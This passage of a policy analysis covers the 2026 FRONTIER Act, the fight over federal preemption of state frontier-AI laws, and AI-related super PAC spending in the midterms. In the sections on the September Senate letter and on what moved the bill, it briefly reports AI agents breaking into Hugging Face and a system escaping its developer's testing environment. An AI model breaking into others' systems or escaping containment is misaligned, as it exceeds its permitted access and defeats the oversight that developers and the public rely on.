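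| Federal duties | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors | The same, plus emergency orders against dangerous models | More incident reporting, plus rules for AI that helps build new AI |
| Type | National standard | Temporary freeze with federal duties | Ceiling on three subjects | Floor |

### The June draft and the meaning of "development"

The Great American AI Act ran to 269 pages and also dealt with schools, job training and cybersecurity. Its binding duties applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The draft required these companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits. The auditors would have followed rules written by the Center for AI Standards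 and Innovation, a federal office that the draft would have turned into a regulator with $100 million a year.

In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The draft defined development as what a company does before it deploys a model, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people and businesses used AI.

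Bullock, who had helped expose the loophole in the Cruz–Blackburn deal a year earlier, thought judges would not let states keep a law just because it was worded as a rule about use. He relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a federal law that kept states from regulating slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Court struck down the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, though it was written as a rule for sellers.

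The same reasoning could apply to chatbot laws. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act applies to companies that operate chatbots, but if a company could comply only by retraining the underlying model, a judge might conclude that Idaho was regulating development. Bullock considered this possible for many state laws on chatbots and children, and almost certain for parts of the Texas AI law that Senator Cornyn had wanted to protect in 2025. He also expected the law that Colorado passed in May 2026 to be preempted.

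Trahan's office gave a shorter list, naming a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarks (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The office also said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois had by then passed its law, which requires outside audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also says that the clause could preempt all three states' laws.

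The phrase "specifically regulating" had never appeared in a preemption statute, so neither side could point to a precedent. This uncertainty hurt the states, because a company could sue first and let the courts decide what the words meant.

Public Citizen, Public Knowledge (a technology and consumer rights group) and the AFL-CIO criticized the preemption. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, who belong to Trahan's own party, said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

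### ARI's campaign against a Democratic co-author

The Massachusetts campaign against the bill started before the draft was public. In May, ARI, Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode, the youth group Design It for Us and local chapters of Indivisible, a progressive grassroots network, launched a petition urging Trahan to oppose preemption. ARI then bought advertising aimed at her district. In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, MacKenzie names two of the ads, "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights", and says the campaign highlighted risks to children and civil rights. He describes Trahan as still working on the bill, so the ads probably started around the time the draft came out.

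Obernolte would have been a poor target because he had supported preemption for more than a year and the president, a fellow Republican, was asking for it. Trahan's constituents included many progressives who distrusted both the technology companies and Trump, and without her the bill had no Democratic author. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said that the big technology companies and the Trump administration "would love to see a Democrat push forward their plan".

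The ads told people to call Trahan and sign the petition. Such requests count as grassroots lobbying, and the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute had avoided them in their television spots. But a legislator is more likely to notice an ad that asks people to call her, because her staff answer the calls.

ARI's announcement gives no budget and does not specify whether the ads ran on television, radio or online, so their cost can't be compared with the Alliance's six figures in Washington. The petition had over 4,000 signatures when the ads began. Even if every signer had lived in Trahan's district, they would have made up about half a percent of its residents. But a member of Congress rarely gets thousands of names on a question as technical as preemption, and the organizers included people who knock on doors for Democrats.

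Over forty civil society groups had written to Trahan the week before ARI announced the ads. On June 17 a Massachusetts coalition that included Common Cause, the Disability Law Center and several Indivisible chapters asked her to reconsider. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports their argument that regulators were already behind and that a three-year pause would be dangerous. State Senator Michael Moore and other state lawmakers warned her that a federal framework could gut the state's consumer protections, including its data privacy laws.

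Trahan answered that her plan would change the states' power without taking it away. The federal government would regulate how companies build models, and the states would keep the power to regulate discrimination, deception and consumer harm. In a May op-ed, she had compared AI with the 2020 closing of a Brooks Brothers factory in Haverhill, writing that Congress had watched the jobs disappear and done nothing.

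Her answer was a fair summary of the draft's intention, but it did not address Bullock's problem, that a law about harm to consumers can sometimes work only by changing how a company trains its model. The factory was also a better argument for federal action than for preemption, since Congress can help workers without stopping Massachusetts from doing so.

### The letter from 203 state lawmakers

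On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to remove the preemption. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill had died in March, signed the request a week before his primary. Broadband Breakfast reports that the lawmakers predicted the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", a stronger version of Bullock's worry.

The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Seven months earlier, 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent had signed the letter against preemption in the defense bill. Nearly all of the drop was among Democrats. Some may have hesitated to attack a bill by a fellow Democrat, or the organizers may have wanted an even balance. Republican opposition had hardly shrunk, although Trump had signed his executive order and pressured Utah in the meantime.

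### What the FRONTIER Act changed

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they filed on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The same six had backed the June draft, so the narrower text initially attracted no new House sponsors.

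The preemption clause was the largest change. Section 9(b) of the official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding the disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risk, outside audits of that work, and the reporting of safety incidents to government. States may still pass laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems, including rules on self-harm, sexual content and age checks. They also keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and control over what state agencies buy.

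The hypothetical state of Jefferson would lose its three-day deadline for incident reports and its yearly audit, since Congress would have listed exactly those subjects, but it would keep its chatbot law. Utah's HB 286 would similarly have lost its plan for catastrophic risks but kept its plan for children.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is meant to displace. The word "new" makes that outcome less certain. If a judge took it to mean obligations created after the federal act, the three existing laws would survive, which the sponsors clearly did not intend.

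In exchange, the bill has more federal duties than the states had imposed. It sorts frontier developers by how much they earn and spend.

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan |
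| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also give a licensed outside verifier continuing access, so that it can judge whether the plan is good enough |

The yearly audit checks whether a company did what it promised, while the licensed verifier has the much harder job of judging whether the promise was adequate. A model passes the bill's test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and the verifier estimates a 5 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model could pass, though most people would not accept that risk from a power station. The Commerce Department could write stricter rules for the safety plans themselves, but under this definition a company with optimistic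 forecasts could justify a lot of risk.

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power was not among the catastrophic-risk provisions that Bullock listed in the June draft. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. A company that disobeys could owe $10 million a day.

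No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to an episode in June, when the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock had used the episode to argue that the government needed a proper procedure. Section 8 would also benefit companies, which would get a hearing and a judge.

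### Does the preemption expire?

The June freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Some accounts give the impression that this limit also applies to the FRONTIER Act, probably because they describe the two together. In September, for example, Saxena moved from the FRONTIER Act to "the draft" and its three-year limit, then back to the act.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, has no time limit, and the summary from Trahan's office lists none. The bill would have overridden fewer state laws than the June draft, but permanently. This was a clear improvement for child-safety groups, because the bill no longer threatened their laws. Groups mainly interested in the frontier laws of California and New York stood to lose those laws permanently, whereas the June draft would have suspended them until about 2030.

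The clause also covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. Those duties begin at 10^26 operations, but for preemption, section 9(d) defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a company trained a model with half that much computing power and made it unusually good at biology, the FRONTIER Act would require nothing of the company. Yet if Jefferson ordered the company to disclose its tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, section 9(b) would seem to forbid the order. The section's headings refer to "frontier AI", which might leave room for argument, but the definitions refer only to "an AI model".

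The gap could widen, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

### Why some advocates accepted limited preemption

Broadband Breakfast reports that on July 28 Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the bill. Two of them were probably Encode and AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, since both appear in a collection of endorsements carried by Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its auditing rules and narrower preemption. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft, though both he and Purser still wanted changes.

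Public Knowledge went furthest. It opposed the draft in June because the preemption would have kept states from passing even light rules on transparency and testing, but it offered to work with the sponsors. According to another release on Capitol Releases, it endorsed the July bill because the sponsors had limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules cover. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill the day it was introduced. The group had an obvious reason to support the bill, which would create a market for the kind of verifiers it has been advocating.

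By accepting a limited ceiling, these groups protected their allies' laws on children, privacy and consumers. The largest developers would also face verifiers with access to unredacted records, which neither California nor New York required. States would lose the power to write the rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive the companies' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

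Bullock had made the case for such a bargain before the FRONTIER Act was introduced. He thought it would be very reasonable for Congress to adopt "one-to-one" preemption, replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with strong federal ones on the same subjects. He predicted that most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral.

He based this on the limits of what states can do. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who causes trouble may lose the client. xAI could satisfy California's law with a safety plan that describes its practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The federal government has the experts and the legal authority to set minimum standards and revoke a bad auditor's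 license.

The July bill relies heavily on that license. It protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. The Commerce Department would therefore have to keep verifiers honest, whereas in Illinois the main thing that might keep an auditor honest was the fear of being sued.

The bargain is weakest in its reliance on the Commerce Secretary. Bullock himself noted that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little sympathy for concerns about AI safety. If Lutnick or a successor appointed an indifferent official and licensed weak verifiers, no state could respond by passing its own audit law. Supporters can answer that even if one administration neglects the statute, the next could still use it.

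The other objection concerns future laws. State frontier laws were meant as a beginning, and Bullock expected legislatures to pass stronger ones as the dangers became harder to deny. States have passed such laws far more easily than Congress, so a permanent ceiling could fix the rules of 2026 in place just as the technology outgrows them. Bullock raised this objection to the June draft, which covered every law on AI development. It also applies to the July bill, but only within that bill's three subjects, where the ceiling has no time limit.

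ARI did not join the endorsements and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). By the end of July, the partners in the May petition had therefore taken different positions on Trahan's bill, with Encode praising it and ARI asking her to change it. They disagreed less about the dangers of AI than about the value of a federal regulator that did not yet exist.

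### The September letter to the Senate

Most of them were on the same side again six weeks later, when twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, on September 16. By then, senators had begun working on their own plans. On July 21, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced a bill on testing frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

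The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), makes three demands:

- The government, not the companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models and their development, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should be a floor, leaving states free to add stricter rules.

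The July bill nearly met the demand for audits, at least for the largest companies. It partly met the demand for standards, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety plans but each company would choose its own risk thresholds. It did not meet the third demand at all. Encode and Public Knowledge still signed the letter, though they had praised a bill with a ceiling that summer. These positions are compatible, because a group can prefer a floor and still accept a narrow ceiling if it believes nothing better can pass. The letter was also addressed to a chamber that had not yet settled on a text.

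The twenty signers included Public Citizen, Common Cause and Demand Progress Action on the left and the Institute for Family Studies on the right. The Alliance for Secure AI, whose founder is a Republican, also signed, as did the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. The list was not exclusively liberal, but its bipartisanship was limited. The Institute for Family Studies was the only established conservative organization on it, and the Heritage Foundation and Alliance for a Better Future did not sign.

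The letter's emphasis on catastrophic risk is more surprising than its list of signatories. Demand Progress's May 2025 letter against the moratorium mentioned biological weapons only once. The new letter to senators, which Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports also signed, says advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Child chatbot safety, a major subject of the earlier campaign, appears near the end as one of several other measures that deserve attention.

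The signers pointed to "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and to whistleblowers. Groups that had once needed familiar harms to hold their coalition together could now cite an actual attack by AI agents, on Hugging Face in July. Five individuals who work on the subject also signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

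### What moved the bill

The preemption clause changed twice, and the two changes probably had different causes.

AI incidents can hardly explain the narrowing between June and July. OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. ARI dates the introduction of the FRONTIER Act to the same day, two days before the formal filing, so the sponsors must have settled the bill's main features earlier. The incident did help them present the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, citing a system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week.

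Outside criticism better explains the revision. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the six sponsors, credited input from "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in the same release. The revised clause also addressed each of the critics' objections. Public Knowledge had complained that the earlier clause was too broad, and Bullock had asked for one limited to the subjects that the federal rules would cover.

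The effect of ARI's ads is harder to judge. They warned about children and civil rights, and the July bill protected state laws on both. But Trahan had already said that discrimination would stay with the states, child-safety groups were asking for the same exemption everywhere, and the White House's framework had left room for some rules on children. The bill also kept preemption, which the ads had asked Trahan to oppose. At most, the evidence supports the claim that public pressure at home made her more willing to accept the changes that friendlier critics were offering in private. Encode took part in both the public and the private efforts.

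The November move to a floor looks much more like a result of the election. On November 3 Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan released her outline sixteen days later. While Republicans ran the House, she needed Obernolte to get a hearing, and he wanted a uniform standard. From January she would need the Democrats who had dismissed her June draft. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer its own framework, with fewer concessions on preemption, to Trahan's deal with a Republican. Offering a floor was a way to keep her bill central to the discussion.

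The summer's incidents are more clearly reflected in other parts of the new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The summer's escapes make weak federal rules harder to defend, but they don't settle whether California should be allowed to exceed the federal rules.

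The nonprofits still deserve some credit for the floor. The winning party could have dropped preemption entirely or kept the July compromise. By November, a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies had written to the Senate asking for the arrangement Trahan chose. But the nonprofits had this influence only because of an election in which many other issues mattered.

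### The floor in December 2026

At the beginning of December the floor was still only an outline. Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. In September Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December House vote on a package combining it with the other bills. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill in any case.

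Trahan now risks having no Republican co-author. She can do without Obernolte more easily in a Democratic House than in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats and would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. The bill would then need the signature of a president who has demanded one national standard since 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

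The text will also have to define "more protective", because a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some ways and weaker in others. Suppose the federal law requires reports within fifteen days and covers near misses, while Jefferson requires them within three days but only when someone has been hurt. If judges compare the laws as a whole, only one of them would apply. If judges compare each requirement separately, a developer must follow the three-day deadline for injuries and the federal rule for everything else. Settling the question could take years of lawsuits, and Trahan could avoid some of them by naming the state laws that survive.

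The industry has little reason to like the new version. CCIA, the technology trade group that estimated preemption would save $600 billion, wants a single standard and was not among the organizations that praised even the July bill. Meanwhile, it has had to fight state bills one at a time. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill because of the risk of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

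A floor would give companies the same minimum rules everywhere, but it would do very little to reduce the differences between state laws, because few states have frontier laws weaker than the federal bill. A developer that already follows the rules in California, New York and Illinois would keep those obligations and take on a federal verifier as well. The July ceiling offered such a company something in return for new duties, while the November floor mostly just adds duties. The company might still accept them if it expected a Democratic Congress to write something harsher later, or if it worried more about another improvised order like the one against Fable 5 than about an auditor.

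## Groups and super PACs in the 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, which gave Lori Trahan reason to rewrite her bill around a federal floor. For a year, two rival networks of super PACs had tried to influence what the winners would do about AI. Public First, which Brad Carson helps lead, wanted stronger safeguards. Leading the Future, funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. Both networks supported Republicans as well as Democrats. In the autumn, two newer pro-regulation groups took a harsher approach and bought ads to defeat particular candidates, nearly all of them Republicans.

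### An arm for each party

Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded Public First in late 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) that they meant to back candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Their main organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), so it can lobby without limit and run issue ads. Three super PACs do the election work. Jobs and Democracy spends on Democratic candidates, Defending Our Values spends on Republicans, and the third, also called Public First, can spend on either.

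The separate names are useful because election ads must identify the group that paid for them. A Republican primary voter might distrust an ad from a group that also supports Democrats, but "Defending Our Values" sounds like an ordinary conservative organization. Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics, lists Stewart as the leader of Defending Our Values.

Most of the super PACs' money comes from the nonprofit Public First Action. By the end of September 2026, it had supplied about three-quarters of the $20.7 million raised by Jobs and Democracy, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) puts the nonprofit's share of the Republican arm's $8.4 million at about 94 percent. The few individuals listed as donors to both super PACs include Jan Leike of Anthropic, who gave $100,000 to each, and Todor Markov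 of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, who gave $50,000 to each.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, also has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million.

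| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $75 million in all | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Reported fundraising | More than $140 million, including pledges | $80 million |
| Reported midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 of 17 |

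The spending and results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, gives lower totals from FEC records, with $27.9 million spent by industry super PACs and $44.4 million by super PACs that favor regulation as of November 6. These figures cover only independent expenditures, which pay for messages calling for the election or defeat of a federal candidate. Bloomberg's larger totals probably also include issue ads and state races.

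On either count, the side that wanted regulation spent more. That was hard to foresee in July, when Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described the safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. The safety groups did raise far less, but Leading the Future left much of its money unspent.

Working with both parties also caused Leading the Future trouble early on. One of its two heads, Josh Vlasto, had worked for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes a person "familiar with Trump's thinking" who called it "a slap in the face" that AI companies would pay someone with that background to help elect Democrats.

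### Anthropic's money

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and later clarified that the gift could not pay for election ads. The Intercept analysis *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the condition as a ban on using the money for elections. By November the company had given $40 million. That was half of what Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

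The condition on Anthropic's $40 million gift limits election spending less than it appears to, because Public First Action also lobbies and buys issue ads. The gift can cover those costs, leaving the nonprofit's other $40 million free for elections. By the end of September, it had passed about $23 million to its two party super PACs, well under that amount. Public First could therefore keep its promise to Anthropic and still spend more on elections than it could have without the gift.

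It also means that voters know the source of the money that cannot be spent on election ads, but very little about who gave the rest. One exception is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who personally gave $1 million to the network.

Critics can object that a company should not pay for a campaign to write its own industry's rules. David Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking rules that would hurt startups, and the size of its gift gave more grounds for that suspicion. Public First's supporters can reply that Anthropic would have to obey the rules too, and that the other network's donors had at least as much to gain from weak rules. WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Youngstown, Ohio, described this as corporate rivals funding opposing super PACs.

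The first reply is strong for laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which would require Anthropic to report its own safety incidents. It is weaker for export controls on advanced chips, which Public First also supports, because they hold back Chinese competitors and put little burden on Anthropic. ARI supports the same controls, so a person can want them without owning shares in an AI company. But Anthropic's interest and the public argument both favor the controls, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed to Public First's support.

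### How much went to each party

Public First, a two-party network, seems to have spent mostly on Democratic races. Race-by-race figures from The Intercept's October analysis add up to about $19.5 million in races for Democratic candidates and $7.4 million in Republican ones. Alex Bores of New York accounts for $13.2 million of the Democratic total, and without him the Republican total is slightly larger.

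These figures add up to $26.8 million, but the total given for the whole network on the same date was $24.4 million. Readers can check the figures against FEC filings, where Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values each report their spending separately.

| | Democratic side | Republican side |
|---|---|---|
| Race-by-race figures, late October | $19.5 million | $7.4 million |
| The same without Bores | $6.3 million | $7.4 million |
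| Party super PACs' FEC totals, December 1 | $18.5 million | $7.9 million |
| FEC totals less $13.2 million for Bores | $5.3 million | $7.9 million |

According to the filings, about 70 percent of the two super PACs' spending went to the Democratic side, but outside the Bores race Public First probably spent more on Republicans than on Democrats.

"Probably" is necessary because these totals omit the third super PAC, which can spend on either party. If it paid for part of the Bores campaign, then Jobs and Democracy had more left for other Democrats. The Republican side comes out ahead only if Jobs and Democracy itself spent more than $10.6 million on Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, lists a running total of $3.9 million in the race, so the PAC would have had to spend almost $7 million more in the remaining 13 days. That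 is possible in an expensive primary, but the two party totals alone can't show whether it happened.

The list is also incomplete. It leaves out Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat who was one of Public First's most important winners.

### Ads about everything else

Leading the Future's first two ads, in December 2025, appealed to the two parties differently. One supported Chris Gober, a lawyer running in a Republican primary in Texas. It called him a "Trump Conservative" and praised his support for American technology investment "so we can defeat China", but it never mentioned AI. Leading the Future (2025) said in its announcement that it wanted members of Congress who would pass a "consistent national regulatory framework", a goal viewers could hardly have inferred from the ad.

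The other ad attacked Bores and did mention AI, because his AI law was the reason for attacking him.

*I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that most of the later advertising by both networks did not mention AI and was about health care, the cost of living and corruption. In July, The Nation (2026) described how AI and other single-interest super PACs told Democratic voters that their candidates would stand up to Trump, and told Republican voters that Trump had endorsed theirs. The Brockmans had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC.

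This goes much further than the Alliance for Secure AI's separate ads for Fox and MSNBC viewers, which were both about AI. A network that campaigns against Trump in one district and on his endorsement in another is making opposite promises about a divisive politician.

The American Prospect (2026) argues that the AI industry's super PACs attack their opponents over other issues because AI is unpopular. The crypto industry used the same method against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. This explanation fits Leading the Future well but cannot be complete, because many of Public First's ads also avoided AI even though its cause was popular. Super PACs of every kind use whatever subject they think will win the race. Voters who worry about rent may therefore elect a candidate without learning that he agrees with Public First on frontier models.

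The drawback is that such a candidate has little obligation to support the network's cause. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

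### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Bores, a state assemblyman and the RAISE Act's sponsor, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. A Republican had almost no chance of winning the district, so the Democratic primary would effectively decide the seat.

In its opening ad, Think Big accused Bores of giving "dysfunctional bureaucrats" power over AI, and said his bill would "crush innovation", cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried backed him, which Popular Information found to be inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest.

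The policy dispute was narrower than the ad implied. Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, bringing it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then supported the final version, according to a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but kept opposing Bores because he had wanted a tougher one. Carson was also open to preemption under some conditions, telling the same reporters that it would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington found a comprehensive approach.

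Think Big spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, somewhat above The Intercept's figure. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the year's primaries, by Sledge's count, and about 42 percent of it went to this race. Other groups also spent money on the race, including Dream NYC, a group of Anthropic, OpenAI and Jane Street employees, and You Can Push Back, which belongs to Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple. The race drew more than $40 million in outside money and became the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

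On June 23 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman who had once worked for Michael Bloomberg. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished behind them both.

Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs" who, he said, had decided to make an example of him. He argued that they had meant to make people afraid "to stand up to them" but had instead found out how ready people were to push back. Leading the Future drew the opposite lesson. In November its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and advised "any group, staff member, or failed candidate" who was serious about it to build a broad coalition.

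Lasher's victory makes both accounts less convincing, because he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety himself. If Leading the Future wanted to keep supporters of the law out of Congress, it spent $8 million against one supporter only for another to win. The spending still makes some sense if the group wanted to warn state legislators against writing such laws, since it targeted the bill's sponsor and left the co-sponsor alone.

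The race is evidence that Public First's money has limits. The group outspent its opponent by almost two to one in support of Bores, whose cause was popular, but he lost to Lasher, who agreed with him on AI. Nobody can tell from the result how Bores would have done without either side's ads. Lasher also had local advantages, and voters who cared deeply about AI had little reason to prefer one candidate to the other.

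The attack ads may have hurt Leading the Future more than they helped it. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by tech workers, started that same month to counter the industry's groups. OpenAI employees protested to their management. At the end of September, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

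### The autumn campaigns against candidates

Leading the Future was supposed to work like Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which had shown in 2024 that legislators will fear a group with enough money to end their careers. But by October 2026 it was avoiding fights to unseat legislators. It had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26, though its network had $34 million available. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He suggests that the Bores race led the industry to keep a lower profile, but public anger about data centers was also growing and would have been a good reason to do so anyway.

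Guardrails Alliance adopted the method that Leading the Future was giving up. It opposed candidates whom the industry's super PACs supported. On October 7 it announced $1.2 million in online and streaming ads against two Republicans, Aaron Flint of Montana and Jay Feely of Arizona, and one Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles. Leading the Future had supported all three, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Guardrails Alliance later added two more Republicans to its targets, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina.

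The rule applies equally to both parties, and including Gomez made that believable. But it is unfair to candidates in one respect, because super PACs act without their permission. A politician can become a target because of ads he never asked for, and the most he can do is denounce them.

Tomorrow Together supports Democrats and made no attempt at partisan balance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead the group. It spent $4 million against four House Republicans over their 2025 votes for the moratorium: Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Tom Barrett of Michigan, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that the group then spent another $2.5 million on ads against Senator Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas.

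The House attack was accurate but incomplete. The four had voted for the whole budget bill, which included the moratorium as one subsection, and the House never voted on the moratorium separately. A member who disliked the moratorium could have stopped it that day only by voting against Trump's entire tax program.

The same attack would have failed against Senators Husted and Marshall. Both were among the 99 senators who voted to strip the moratorium clause, so they sided with the nonprofits on the only roll call about the moratorium itself.

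### What happened in November

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They won the majority of the most competitive races that involved AI money.

| Race | Result | AI-related spending |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Annie Andrews (D) beat Darline Graham (R), 51.1–46.7 | $4.8 million for Graham from super PACs tied to Leading the Future |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) beat Dan Osborn (independent), 50.3–43.7 | $274,000 for Ricketts from Public First |
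| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) beat Scott Singer (R), 51.5–46.4 | $260,000 for Moskowitz from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Singer from Public First |
| Montana, 1st District | Flint (R) conceded to Sam Forstag (D), who led 51.5–45.7 | $590,000 for Flint from Leading the Future; Guardrails Alliance against him |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Buckhout (R) conceded to Don Davis (D), who led 50.1–46.8 | Leading the Future for Buckhout; Guardrails Alliance against her |
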